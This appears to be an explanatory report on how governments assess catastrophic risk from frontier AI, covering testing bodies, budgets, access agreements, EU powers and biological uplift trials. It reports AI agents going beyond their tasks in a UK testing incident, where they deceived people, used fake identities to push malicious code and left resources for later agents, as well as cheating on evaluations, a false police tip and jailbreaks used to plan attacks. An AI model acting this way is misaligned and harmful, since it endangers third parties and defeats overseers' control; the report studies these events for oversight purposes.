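# How governments assess catastrophic risk from frontier AI: evidence, probability and institutional capacity

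## What is a government risk assessor asked to judge about frontier AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) that companies build on them. Since 2023 governments have set up small expert bodies to judge whether such systems could cause mass harm. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The US Department of Commerce has a testing centre called CAISSI, which was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026. Staff at both bodies test models, often before public release, and pass the results to people who must decide what to do.

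One such decision concerned GPT‑5.6, a family of models that OpenAI announced on 26 June 2026. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) presented the flagship, Sol, as the company's most capable model yet for cybersecurity, with broad gains in biology. At the US government's request, only a small group of partners got access at first. According to an Axios story, CAISI then tested the model and the Commerce Department approved a wide launch. Business Standard carried the story as *OpenAI gets US govt's approval for broad rollout of advanced GPT-5.6 model*, and Reuters could not immediately verify it. The public release followed on 9 July, thirteen days after the preview, as Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*.

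An official who advises on a release like this one has to estimate four things:

- what the model can do;
- who would misuse it, or how it might act without anyone asking it to;
- which of those attempts existing defences would stop;
- how large the harm would be if the defences failed.

Company tests mostly provide evidence about the model's abilities. OpenAI tested Sol on Chromium and Firefox, the code behind widely used web browsers. The model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but under the test conditions it did not assemble a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI therefore placed it below the "Critical" cyber threshold in its own safety framework, but conceded that benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way in which people might use the model or combine it with other tools. For an assessor, the result is something like a lower bound, because a patient attacker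 with better tools might get further.

Capability tests cannot show who would try to use a model to cause harm. US officials had foreign military and intelligence services in mind as well as ordinary cyberattackers, and judging what those groups want is intelligence work. An AI agent may also act without being prompted, in which case there may be no ill-intentioned user. The Associated Press article *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) mentions an agent that sent police in Philadelphia a false tip about an unsolved homicide. In the same article, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor explains that older tests miss such behaviour because they check only whether the agent finished its task, such as booking a flight, and ignore the steps along the way, where the serious mistake may lie.

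The evidence on safeguards is mixed. OpenAI trained Sol to refuse dangerous requests, added automatic checks on its output, and used over 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time to search for "universal jailbreaks", tricks that defeat the safeguards across many kinds of request. Yet MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of the US Congress, got past the safeguards on Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT in less than 12 hours each. They used the answers, together with outside sources and their own experience, to plan an explosive attack and an attack on the electrical grid. GAO judged the plans largely viable, but said a real attack's success would depend on circumstances beyond anything the platforms supplied. The harm from a successful bypass also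 depends partly on how quickly defenders use the same models to repair their own systems. OpenAI claims that Sol is better at finding and fixing flaws than at reliably carrying out attacks from start to finish.

### What the terms mean

Catastrophic risk is the possibility of harm on the scale of mass deaths or national breakdown, though writers set the threshold differently. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) sorts its scenarios into three levels of severity: systemic or national, global catastrophic, and existential. Readers need to know which level a probability of "AI catastrophe" refers to before they can interpret it.

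Risk assessment is working out what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be. Risk management is deciding what to do about it, which involves values and costs as well as facts. People who agree on the assessment can still disagree about what to do. The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea" but disliked the government "picking the customers". His complaint was about risk management, so a better test of Sol's hacking ability would not have answered it.

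Uplift is how much an AI system increases a person's ability to cause a given harm, compared with the tools available without it. A model that explains something already in every textbook gives little uplift, even if the answer looks alarming. This comparison was central to a dispute that began on 12 June, two weeks before the GPT-5.6 preview. The US government ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced systems, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company complied by shutting both off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic described the government's evidence as a narrow bypass that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. If so, the uplift was about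 zero, but Anthropic also said that the government's letter contained no specifics, so its account can't be checked against the letter.

Using rival models as the baseline also has a weakness. If each new model is acceptable as long as it adds little to the last one, the models on the market can become dangerous through a series of small steps, without any single release showing much uplift. Using the tools that existed before AI as the baseline avoids this problem but makes almost every new model look worrying. An assessor has to choose a baseline and state it.

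Institutional capacity is an assessor's staff, money, access to models, methods, legal powers, independence and influence on decisions. The term is easily confused with "capability". Mengesha and colleagues use "capability" for something a government must be able to do in a crisis, such as shutting down a deployed model, and "capacity" for how much of that ability the government has.

### Three kinds of not knowing

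A roulette wheel has known odds. Anyone can work out the chance of red by counting the pockets, and a few thousand spins will confirm the answer. The buyer of a particular second-hand car faces unknown odds. She knows what a breakdown is and that one could happen this year, but she lacks the figures to say how likely it is. A mechanic's inspection would help her estimate the chance.

Under deep uncertainty, which is worse, experts cannot agree on how the system works, how likely the outcomes are, or how to value them. Parents who wonder what a newborn should learn for a working life that ends around 2090 face this kind of uncertainty, which no inspection can resolve. They cannot list the jobs that will exist, economists would give them conflicting answers, and the family may not agree on what a good career is.

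A judgement on frontier AI involves all three. How often a model completes a given simulated attack is close to the roulette case, because a tester can run the simulation a hundred times and count. Whether some criminal group will try a real attack this year is closer to the car case. How soon AI systems might slip out of human control, and by what route, is a matter of deep uncertainty. Mengesha and colleagues note that expert timelines for AI disagree by orders of magnitude. The OECD, an intergovernmental body for economic policy, has drawn up scenarios to 2030 that range from a plateau to accelerating progress. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) reports the OECD's view that present evidence cannot rule out any of them. The danger is that an assessor will treat the part that can be counted as the whole risk, because it is the only part with a precise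 figure.

### Tester, adviser, regulator, decision-maker

News reports often speak of "the government" assessing a model, which runs together four jobs.

A tester measures what a model does. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), for example, examines leading systems before and after deployment and gives its findings to developers and policymakers, according to its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). It cannot forbid a release. An adviser weighs test results with other evidence and tells decision-makers what the evidence as a whole implies. The US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology currently has this role because President Trump has commissioned it to report on AI risks.

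A regulator can bind a company by law. The US Commerce Department acted as a regulator when it used export controls against Anthropic. It lifted the controls on 30 June after the company agreed, among other things, to report malicious activity, but kept the option of reimposing them (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). A political decision-maker chooses between safety, commerce and national advantage, and answers to voters for that choice. The White House had this role in the American cases.

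A government assessor can test a model without having much say in what happens to it. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model only days before the model went offline, and that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on what followed. The outcome came from a struggle among people close to the president. Quartz (2026) credits CAISI with evaluating GPT-5.6, but Transformer describes it as peripheral to the decision on that model too.

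Governments also combine the jobs of setting a standard and judging who meets it. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), invites developers to give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, uses a classified test of cyber ability to determine which models are covered. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that one official does both jobs, with nobody outside to catch a mistake. Combining such roles is not unusual. The US road-safety agency both crash-tests cars and writes the safety standards, but it publishes its crash data so that others can find its errors.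 Outsiders cannot check a classified benchmark in this way.

### Why the task is hard

Government risk assessors cannot estimate the likelihood of an AI catastrophe from past frequency, as a road-safety agency can with crashes, because none on the scale defined above has happened. Ordinary planning tools are poorly suited to this problem. The UK's National Security Risk Assessment, which ranks threats by likelihood and impact, excludes emerging risks more than two years away and those with an assessed likelihood below 1 in 100,000 per year, according to Mengesha and colleagues. To apply that likelihood cut-off to an AI disaster, officials would need a probability that they have no past frequency to calculate from. Smaller harms that are already happening, including scams, fraud and some misuse in cyberattacks, offer some help, but Xavier points out that systematic data on how common and how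 serious they are remain thin. Even a thorough count of frauds would be of little use in estimating the chance of an engineered pandemic.

Models also change faster than assessors can finish a careful study. GAO ran its tests in spring 2026, dated its report 16 October and published it on 18 November. In the meantime, OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 family, including a mid-priced model, Terra, which it says is competitive with GPT-5.5 at half the price. If that claim is even roughly right, a finding about who can afford a given ability can go out of date within one product generation. GAO accepted Anthropic's criticism that the tests captured a single point in time and involved too few trials for statistical significance, but running enough trials would have made the study even slower.

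The companies under assessment hold the models, the usage records and most of the test results, and government testers get access by agreement. In May 2026 CAISI announced such agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, which helps because testing a model with its safeguards on measures the safeguards as much as the model. Even so, when CAISI tested GPT-5.6, OpenAI sent its own technical staff to Washington to answer the centre's questions. Companies also set their own danger thresholds. Mengesha and colleagues find that these thresholds differ substantially between developers, and that there is no reliable way to confirm whether a model has crossed one.

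Governments can also keep their review standards secret, which makes it hard for companies to produce evidence that meets them. By 13 October 2026 the US administration had not published its review framework, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models the framework covers among the things outsiders did not know.

### Two ways to be wrong

An assessor can miss a real danger or raise a false alarm. With the same evidence, reducing one error tends to increase the other. Suppose, for example, that 10 of the 100 models under review are dangerous. Dangerous models usually score higher on the available test, but the two groups' scores overlap.

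| Score needed to raise the alarm | Dangerous models missed (of 10) | Harmless models stopped (of 90) |
|---|---|---|
| High | 4 | 9 |
| Low | 1 | 27 |

Lowering the bar catches three more dangerous models and stops eighteen more harmless ones. No setting eliminates both errors, because some dangerous models have the same score as some harmless ones. Reducing both requires evidence that better distinguishes the two groups, which could come from more trials or access to a model without its safeguards. At the low bar, 27 of the 36 alarms are false because dangerous models are rare in the example. An assessor may still be right to set the bar there if one miss could kill enough people.

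False alarms also do harm, including to safety. OpenAI argued that restricted access keeps the best tools from the people who defend computer networks. Anthropic warned that applying the standard behind the June order to every developer would halt nearly all new releases. Both companies have a stake in these decisions, but the point about defenders holds regardless.

Waiting for better evidence sometimes avoids the trade-off, but it has its own drawbacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma". In Xavier's summary, governments that act too early may lock in weak or badly aimed measures, while those that wait may leave people exposed to harm in the meantime. Thirteen days of restricted access to GPT-5.6 allowed some testing, with modest drawbacks. If the same delay had come after a public release, anyone could have used the model while it was being tested.

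Setting the threshold is part of risk management because it requires a value judgement about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. The assessor's job is to report how many errors of each kind a given threshold would produce. Officials do not always state their threshold or its expected errors. On 3 December 2026 the White House repeated "the government's assessment" that recent AI discoveries in cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Readers cannot tell from this statement what probability the government had in mind or how large a chance of being wrong it had accepted.

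## What staff, money, access and powers do today's assessors have?

An assessor can reduce both kinds of error only by getting better evidence, which takes skilled staff, money and access to models. UK AISI has the staff and the money but cannot compel companies to do anything. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models, can compel companies but has had its full powers only since 2 August 2026. The US assessor, CAISI (CAISSI since autumn 2026), has a small budget and no powers over companies, although most leading developers are American.

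| | UK AISI | CAISI (US) | EU AI Office and scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than three times CAISI's | Less than a third of UK AISI's | Over 125 in 2025, across all its work; panel of up to 60 outside experts |
| Yearly budget | Roughly $80m to $90m | $10m, or $15m with a temporary loan | Part of the European Commission's budget |
| Basis of access to models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | Law |
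| Legal powers over developers | None | None | Can demand information, evaluate models, require changes and impose fines |
| Are findings published? | Often, on its website | The administration stopped its reports in June 2026 | The AI Act sets no general duty to publish test results |

The AI Office's headcount includes lawyers, economists and policy staff, so the number who could test a model is smaller.

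### Budgets

Reports put CAISI's annual budget at either $10m or $15m, depending on whether they count a temporary loan. Congress appropriated up to $10m for fiscal year 2026. CAISI also had a $10m loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government IT. The loan was spread over fiscal years 2025 and 2026, adding about $5m a year. Transformer includes it, while the Associated Press counts only the yearly allocation. Fiscal 2026 ended on 30 September, so on that schedule the loan had run out before the Associated Press article appeared in November. The lower figure is probably the better guide to CAISI's current budget.

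The same difference explains why the two accounts give different multiples for UK AISI, even though they roughly agree about its budget. Transformer says the institute has almost six times CAISI's funding, which is just under $90m if CAISI has $15m. The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of the British one, which makes the British budget about $80m if CAISI has $10m.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that CAISI would need at least $84m a year to carry out all its tasks under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. A minimal version, with basic tests and little contact with industry or foreign partners, would cost $26m, close to the $27m in the president's budget request for fiscal 2027. IFP listed CAISI's tasks, estimated the staff needed for each and assumed that each technical employee would cost about $350,000 a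 year, including overheads. Building tests and standards takes the largest share ($24.6m), and running the tests and monitoring the field takes another $13.7m.

IFP's $84m figure is close to UK AISI's budget, but this is weak confirmation because IFP used UK AISI's staffing as one of its comparisons. IFP's allowance for computing may be too low, at 8% of staff and overhead costs, or under $6m a year. AISI has found that agents can solve harder tasks when testers raise the limit on computing, so a tester who limits computing to save money will understate what a model can do. IFP also calculates that the US would have to spend $850m a year to match the UK's effort as a share of total government spending, but this is a poor guide to need because a test costs about the same regardless of the size of the country paying for it.

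### Hiring against private-sector pay

In June 2023 the UK's science and technology department employed one AI researcher, according to AISI (2024). Within a year AISI had more than 30 technical researchers, despite paying less than the private sector (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser at the institute, attributes the hiring to its mission and some changes to the hiring rules. In GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, he describes a pilot scheme called "Class Approvals", which lets the institute hire specialists faster while keeping interviews and oversight.

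Wallich also lists obstacles that higher pay would not remove. Rigid promotion structures frustrate specialists. Name-blind applications and standard interview panels, meant to make hiring fair, can make it harder to spot someone with a rare technical skill. Security clearance is slow, and it can keep experts without a long history of UK residence from sharing what they know in classified settings. The clearance problem is serious for an assessor because the people who understand a model best may be unable to see the intelligence on who wants to misuse it.

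CAISI faces a similar problem under American federal pay rules. IFP's cost estimate assumes a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington in 2025, but IFP says senior researchers and team leaders would need more. CAISI has also had no permanent director since the last one resigned after a few months.

### Access by agreement

Under a voluntary testing agreement, a developer lets government staff test a model before and after its release. CAISI made its first such agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. It made agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

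Developers often give assessors versions of a model with reduced safeguards, but assessors also need the ordinary version to test how well its safeguards hold up against someone trying to get past them. Outsiders can test the ordinary version once it is on sale. They need the company's help to get a version with reduced safeguards, which is why an access agreement is so valuable to a government.

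Edwards (2026) explains in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that the agreements also allow CAISI to test in classified settings and to bring in other agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). CAISI needs their help because a small centre of computer scientists cannot judge by itself whether a model's advice on a pathogen or a nuclear device would work. IFP expects CAISI to develop tests for this with the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security.

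CAISI's count of more than 40 evaluations is hard to interpret because an evaluation might be a quick benchmark or weeks of expert probing. Transformer offers some evidence on quality, noting that OpenAI's published safety documentation for GPT-5.6, and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable, list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. This probably reflects a difference in resources, but the companies wrote those documents, and some of CAISI's findings may be classified.

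Outsiders can check UK AISI's work more easily because it publishes much of it, including reports on individual models, methods and failures. CAISI stopped publishing its own reports in June, on the administration's instructions. Some of its work has still reached the public through UK AISI. In July the two bodies published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, which found it behind the leading closed American models in cyber ability.

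A developer that shares a model voluntarily can also stop sharing it, sometimes for good reasons. After Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests, Anthropic paused external evaluations while it added safeguards. It resumed them at the end of August with new conditions, according to Dey in *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks*. Outside organisations that test models with reduced cyber safeguards must now run them on isolated computers, with no internet access by default, and monitor the models throughout. These precautions are sensible, but they also mean that Anthropic sets the conditions for outside tests of its own models.

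### Seventeen days without early access

In September 2026 the US government became another obstacle to UK AISI's access. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later *Politico* reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold the new models from UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relays that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a senior US official defended it on the grounds that "they're American companies". The official also said that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. If so, the policy did not stop UK AISI from finding vulnerabilities in GPT-5.6 that OpenAI listed when it released the model.

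In a letter published in September, UK AISI said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had access to the model Mythos 5.1.

On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request, so American developers could again give the institute early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) repeated the report and noted that neither the companies nor the president's representatives had immediately commented. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, but that is the gap between the two newspaper reports, and the actual interruption may have been longer or shorter. British ministers never confirmed a general loss of access. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the institute was now testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express'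 *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. He added that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

The practical damage was probably small. UK AISI continued to publish during the gap, including a study of GPT-6 Astra on 28 September. But models had reached the public during the dispute, and no British law obliged the companies to show them to the institute first. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that changing this would take legislation. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute does not seek to impose requirements on developers. In October the government pledged, among other things, to consider stronger legal protections. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said in IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that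 the pledges contained no new regulatory power and no obligation on developers.

A British law would strengthen the institute's position with the companies, but it might not settle a dispute like this one. If the US government asked a developer to withhold a model and the British government required the developer to share it, the developer would have to disobey one of them or stay out of the British market.

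### Executive Order 14409

The US government has its own review process under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order has a broad purpose, which includes protecting federal computer systems against AI-enabled attacks. A small group of national-security officials builds classified cyber benchmarks, and the NSA's director uses them to decide which new models the order covers. If the developer agrees, the government gets access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, ahead of a wider release.

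Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the White House had finalised the details of the voluntary tests by 4 August. Under the order, the government gets access to a model before the developer's partners do. In the June review of GPT-5.6, by contrast, OpenAI's partners already had the model during the thirteen days before its public release.

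A developer that declines a review breaks no law, but it may still feel it has little choice. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls the order "voluntary in form" and describes the institutional machinery behind it as significant. Ten days after the order was signed, the government used export controls against Anthropic, and any company considering refusing a review knows the government could do so again.

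The order's benchmarks measure only cyber ability, so a model that greatly helped someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not become a covered model. The 30-day limit is long enough to run an automated hacking challenge hundreds of times, but usually too short for a trial that recruits people and measures how much a model helps them in a laboratory.

The order also does little to build up CAISI. It gives the power to designate models to the NSA, which has far more resources and experience of secret work but publishes much less. Transformer reported over the summer that CAISI was nonetheless expected to have a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards. The order's secrecy has an obvious justification, since a published cyber benchmark would help developers train for the test and might also help attackers. The Federation of American Scientists wants federally funded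 research centres to assess the benchmark, which would allow an outside check without publication.

### What the EU can compel

A company that sells a general-purpose model in the EU cannot opt out of oversight in this way. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models through its AI Office. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model when the company's answers are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Commission can request access through a programming interface or to the source code, and can appoint independent experts to test the model.

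A provider that refuses access or supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of €20bn, the maximum is €600m. The Commission can also require a provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model.

Article 68 adds a scientific panel of experts who must be independent of AI providers. The panel advises the AI Office and helps it develop tests. Under Article 90, it can issue a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. The alert must set out the facts and the reasons for concern. After informing a board of member-state representatives, the Commission may then use its powers to demand information or evaluate the model.

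An alert does not oblige the Commission to act, but it puts a reasoned warning from independent scientists on the record, which makes inaction harder to defend. The panel cannot demand information from a company directly. It has to ask the Commission to do so and show that it needs the information for its work. Many of its suspicions will therefore have to start from public material, such as companies' safety documents and other testers' reports. The US administration removed one of these sources when it stopped CAISI from publishing.

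Unlike UK AISI, the AI Office would not depend on a company's goodwill if Washington asked the company to hold back a model already on the EU market. Its position is weaker before release, because the Act mainly governs models that companies place on that market. It is too early to tell how readily the Commission will use its powers. At the end of August, Dey said EU regulators were in talks with Anthropic and OpenAI.

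Legal authority also does not give assessors the skill to test a model well. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) examined the preparedness of 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to 31 August 2026. Most countries did relatively well on institutions and organisation, and worse on technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The method could understate the abilities of governments that test in secret, but the overall pattern is plausible because a government can create an office much faster than it can train people to run difficult tests.

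### Can assessors test safely?

Even an experienced tester can cause an incident. In July 2026, UK AISI ran a routine exercise to compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an AI agent tries to solve a security challenge, such as finding protected data. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff tested seven models in 122 runs. They deliberately gave the agents internet access, as a human attacker would have, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous behaviour.

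In 10 of the 122 runs, agents went beyond the task and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. Agents also tried to deceive other people directly, and one left messages and accounts that later agents found and used. A human reviewer rejected the malicious code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

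| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

These figures do not show that Mythos 5 misbehaves one time in five, because the runs were not independent and most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent. Some agents built on what earlier ones had left behind. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. The prompt is only a partial explanation, since agents acted this way in some runs with the correct instructions. AISI could not yet say when, or whether, the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

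The behaviour continued from 25 to 28 July, when general security monitoring picked up unusual data leaving a test system. Nobody had set up monitoring of the test itself. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert, and the institute informed OpenAI on 3 August. AISI concluded that open internet access had been an acceptable risk with earlier models, and that it had not reconsidered this quickly enough as models improved. It had some warning from its own research. On 21 July it had reported finding cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, and in April it had described an agent that worked out, from inside a supposedly sealed test environment, which organisation was running it.

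UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and made three changes with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cyber defence authority. It tightened control over internet access, which staff must now justify for each test. It introduced monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions during a run. Staff also now design tests on the assumption that an agent may exceed its task. They limit in advance what it could reach and check that it can solve the challenge by the intended route. On 1 October, AISI said in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its evaluations, though work on security remained.

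These precautions make the tests less realistic. Real attackers can use the whole internet, so an agent tested with restricted access may look less capable than it would be if they used it. UK AISI hopes to keep most of the realism by controlling precisely which connections an agent can make, but it will not always know which blocked connection would have changed the result.

Progress in the models also makes assessment harder. In December, UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, with their cyber safeguards off, had solved its hardest cyber range in every completed run, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. GPT-5.6 Sol had never solved it. The National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the results did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But the institute will need harder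 challenges to measure the next generation of models, and its account of the July incident suggests that agents are most likely to go out of bounds on near-impossible tasks.

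## How is evidence from different sciences combined into one judgement?

Testers can measure a model's hacking ability by letting it attack a simulated network, but they can't run the equivalent test for biological weapons, because building a weapon would be dangerous and illegal. Researchers instead use harmless substitute tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Even then, a study of AI and weapons development may accidentally breach national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. To judge whether AI makes a biological attack more likely, an assessor therefore has to combine partial evidence from computer scientists, biologists, companies, intelligence officers and historians.

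### What each kind of evidence can show

Capability evaluations are usually the quickest evidence to get. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that the best models in 2025 scored about 60% higher than biology PhD holders on a private set of open-ended questions, or about 61% against the experts' average of 38%. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology experiments. These scores measure what a model knows when it is given a ready-made question, but a beginner whose cells are dying has to notice the problem, describe it and recognise a wrong answer. Bengio and colleagues call the difference between performance on tests and usefulness in practice the "evaluation gap".

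In expert red-teaming, specialists play the attacker and try to get dangerous help from a model despite its safeguards. UK AISI has found universal jailbreaks for every system it has tested, but some took far more work than others. Defeating the safeguards against biological misuse took an expert 10 minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later. An assessor can learn from such results how well safeguards hold up against a skilled attacker, but little about what the attacker gains, because the institute measures how often the model complies, and a compliant answer may be wrong or useless to a novice.

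A controlled uplift trial comes closest to measuring how much AI would help an attacker. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI and compare how many succeed. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the AI group does better just because its members are more capable. But trials are slow and expensive, the tasks are harmless substitutes for the real ones, and the volunteers may be less determined than a terrorist group.

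Incident reports come from real use. *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (Panjabi, 2026) describes Anthropic's disclosure of five cases of biological misuse of its models. One involved a researcher studying how H5N1 bird flu adapts to mammals. The company banned the accounts. As Panjabi notes, such a disclosure doesn't show what the AI could and could not help the person do. The number of reported cases also depends on how hard a company looks, and it leaves out people who download open-weight models and run them on their own computers.

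None of this evidence identifies the people who want to carry out an attack, but intelligence agencies can look for suspicious purchases, recruitment and messages. News that a capable group was seeking pathogens might matter more than any test score. The AI Security Institute passes its findings to national security partners, who can consider them alongside classified information. Outside scientists usually can't, because much of the relevant material is classified, particularly material about states. Finding no plot is weak evidence that none exists, since a person working alone may tell nobody.

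The record of past biological attacks is too short to give a reliable rate, and because it predates modern AI, it can't show how much AI changes the odds. It does suggest that skill has been a serious obstacle, which is a good reason to watch for AI that reduces the need for it. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, yet its attempts at biological attacks killed nobody. In 2001 letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States, and the FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory.

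### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of how much AI helps beginners with this kind of laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people from the Boston area with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The volunteers worked without guidance in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to have both the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that block dangerous content. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked.

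The five tasks modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. Participants had to measure small volumes of liquid, grow human cells, assemble DNA, produce virus particles and measure RNA. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

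The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059), but among people who attended at least 35 sessions the difference was significant (79.7% against 62.5%). AI users also succeeded at this task about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group completed the step.

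Because so few people finished the harder tasks, the researchers later pooled the results in a statistical model. Under the model's assumptions, they estimate that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (a modest reduction) to 2.62 (well over double). The same model gives a probability of about 86% that AI helps at all. These estimates deserve less trust than the main result because the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance.

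The trial's biggest weakness is that so few people succeeded in either group. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Given the rates they saw, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. The main result therefore doesn't prove that AI gives beginners no help.

The trial also left out parts of a real attack, such as obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the tasks into one continuous project. All the participants were beginners, and a trained biologist might get more from the same models because she would know what to ask and could spot wrong answers. Developers have released several generations of models since the trial. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

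### Why UK AISI's results look more alarming

UK AISI also compared non-experts who used frontier models with non-experts who had only the internet. The AI users had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for recovering a virus, with an interval from 2.8 to 7.9. This figure isn't directly comparable with the trial's 1.4, which is a ratio of success rates rather than odds. For example, if 20% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, 4.7 times the odds would mean 54% of the AI group had done so, which is 2.7 times the success rate.

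Even after that adjustment, the effect the institute found looks larger, probably because writing instructions is easier than carrying them out. In the trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense if much of the skill comes from seeing how something is done.

The UK AI Security Institute's comparisons with PhD holders measure the model by itself. A model can outscore a virologist on written problems and still be of little help to a student who asks it the wrong question. The institute acknowledges that knowledge alone is far from enough to match the laboratory support that PhD researchers give.

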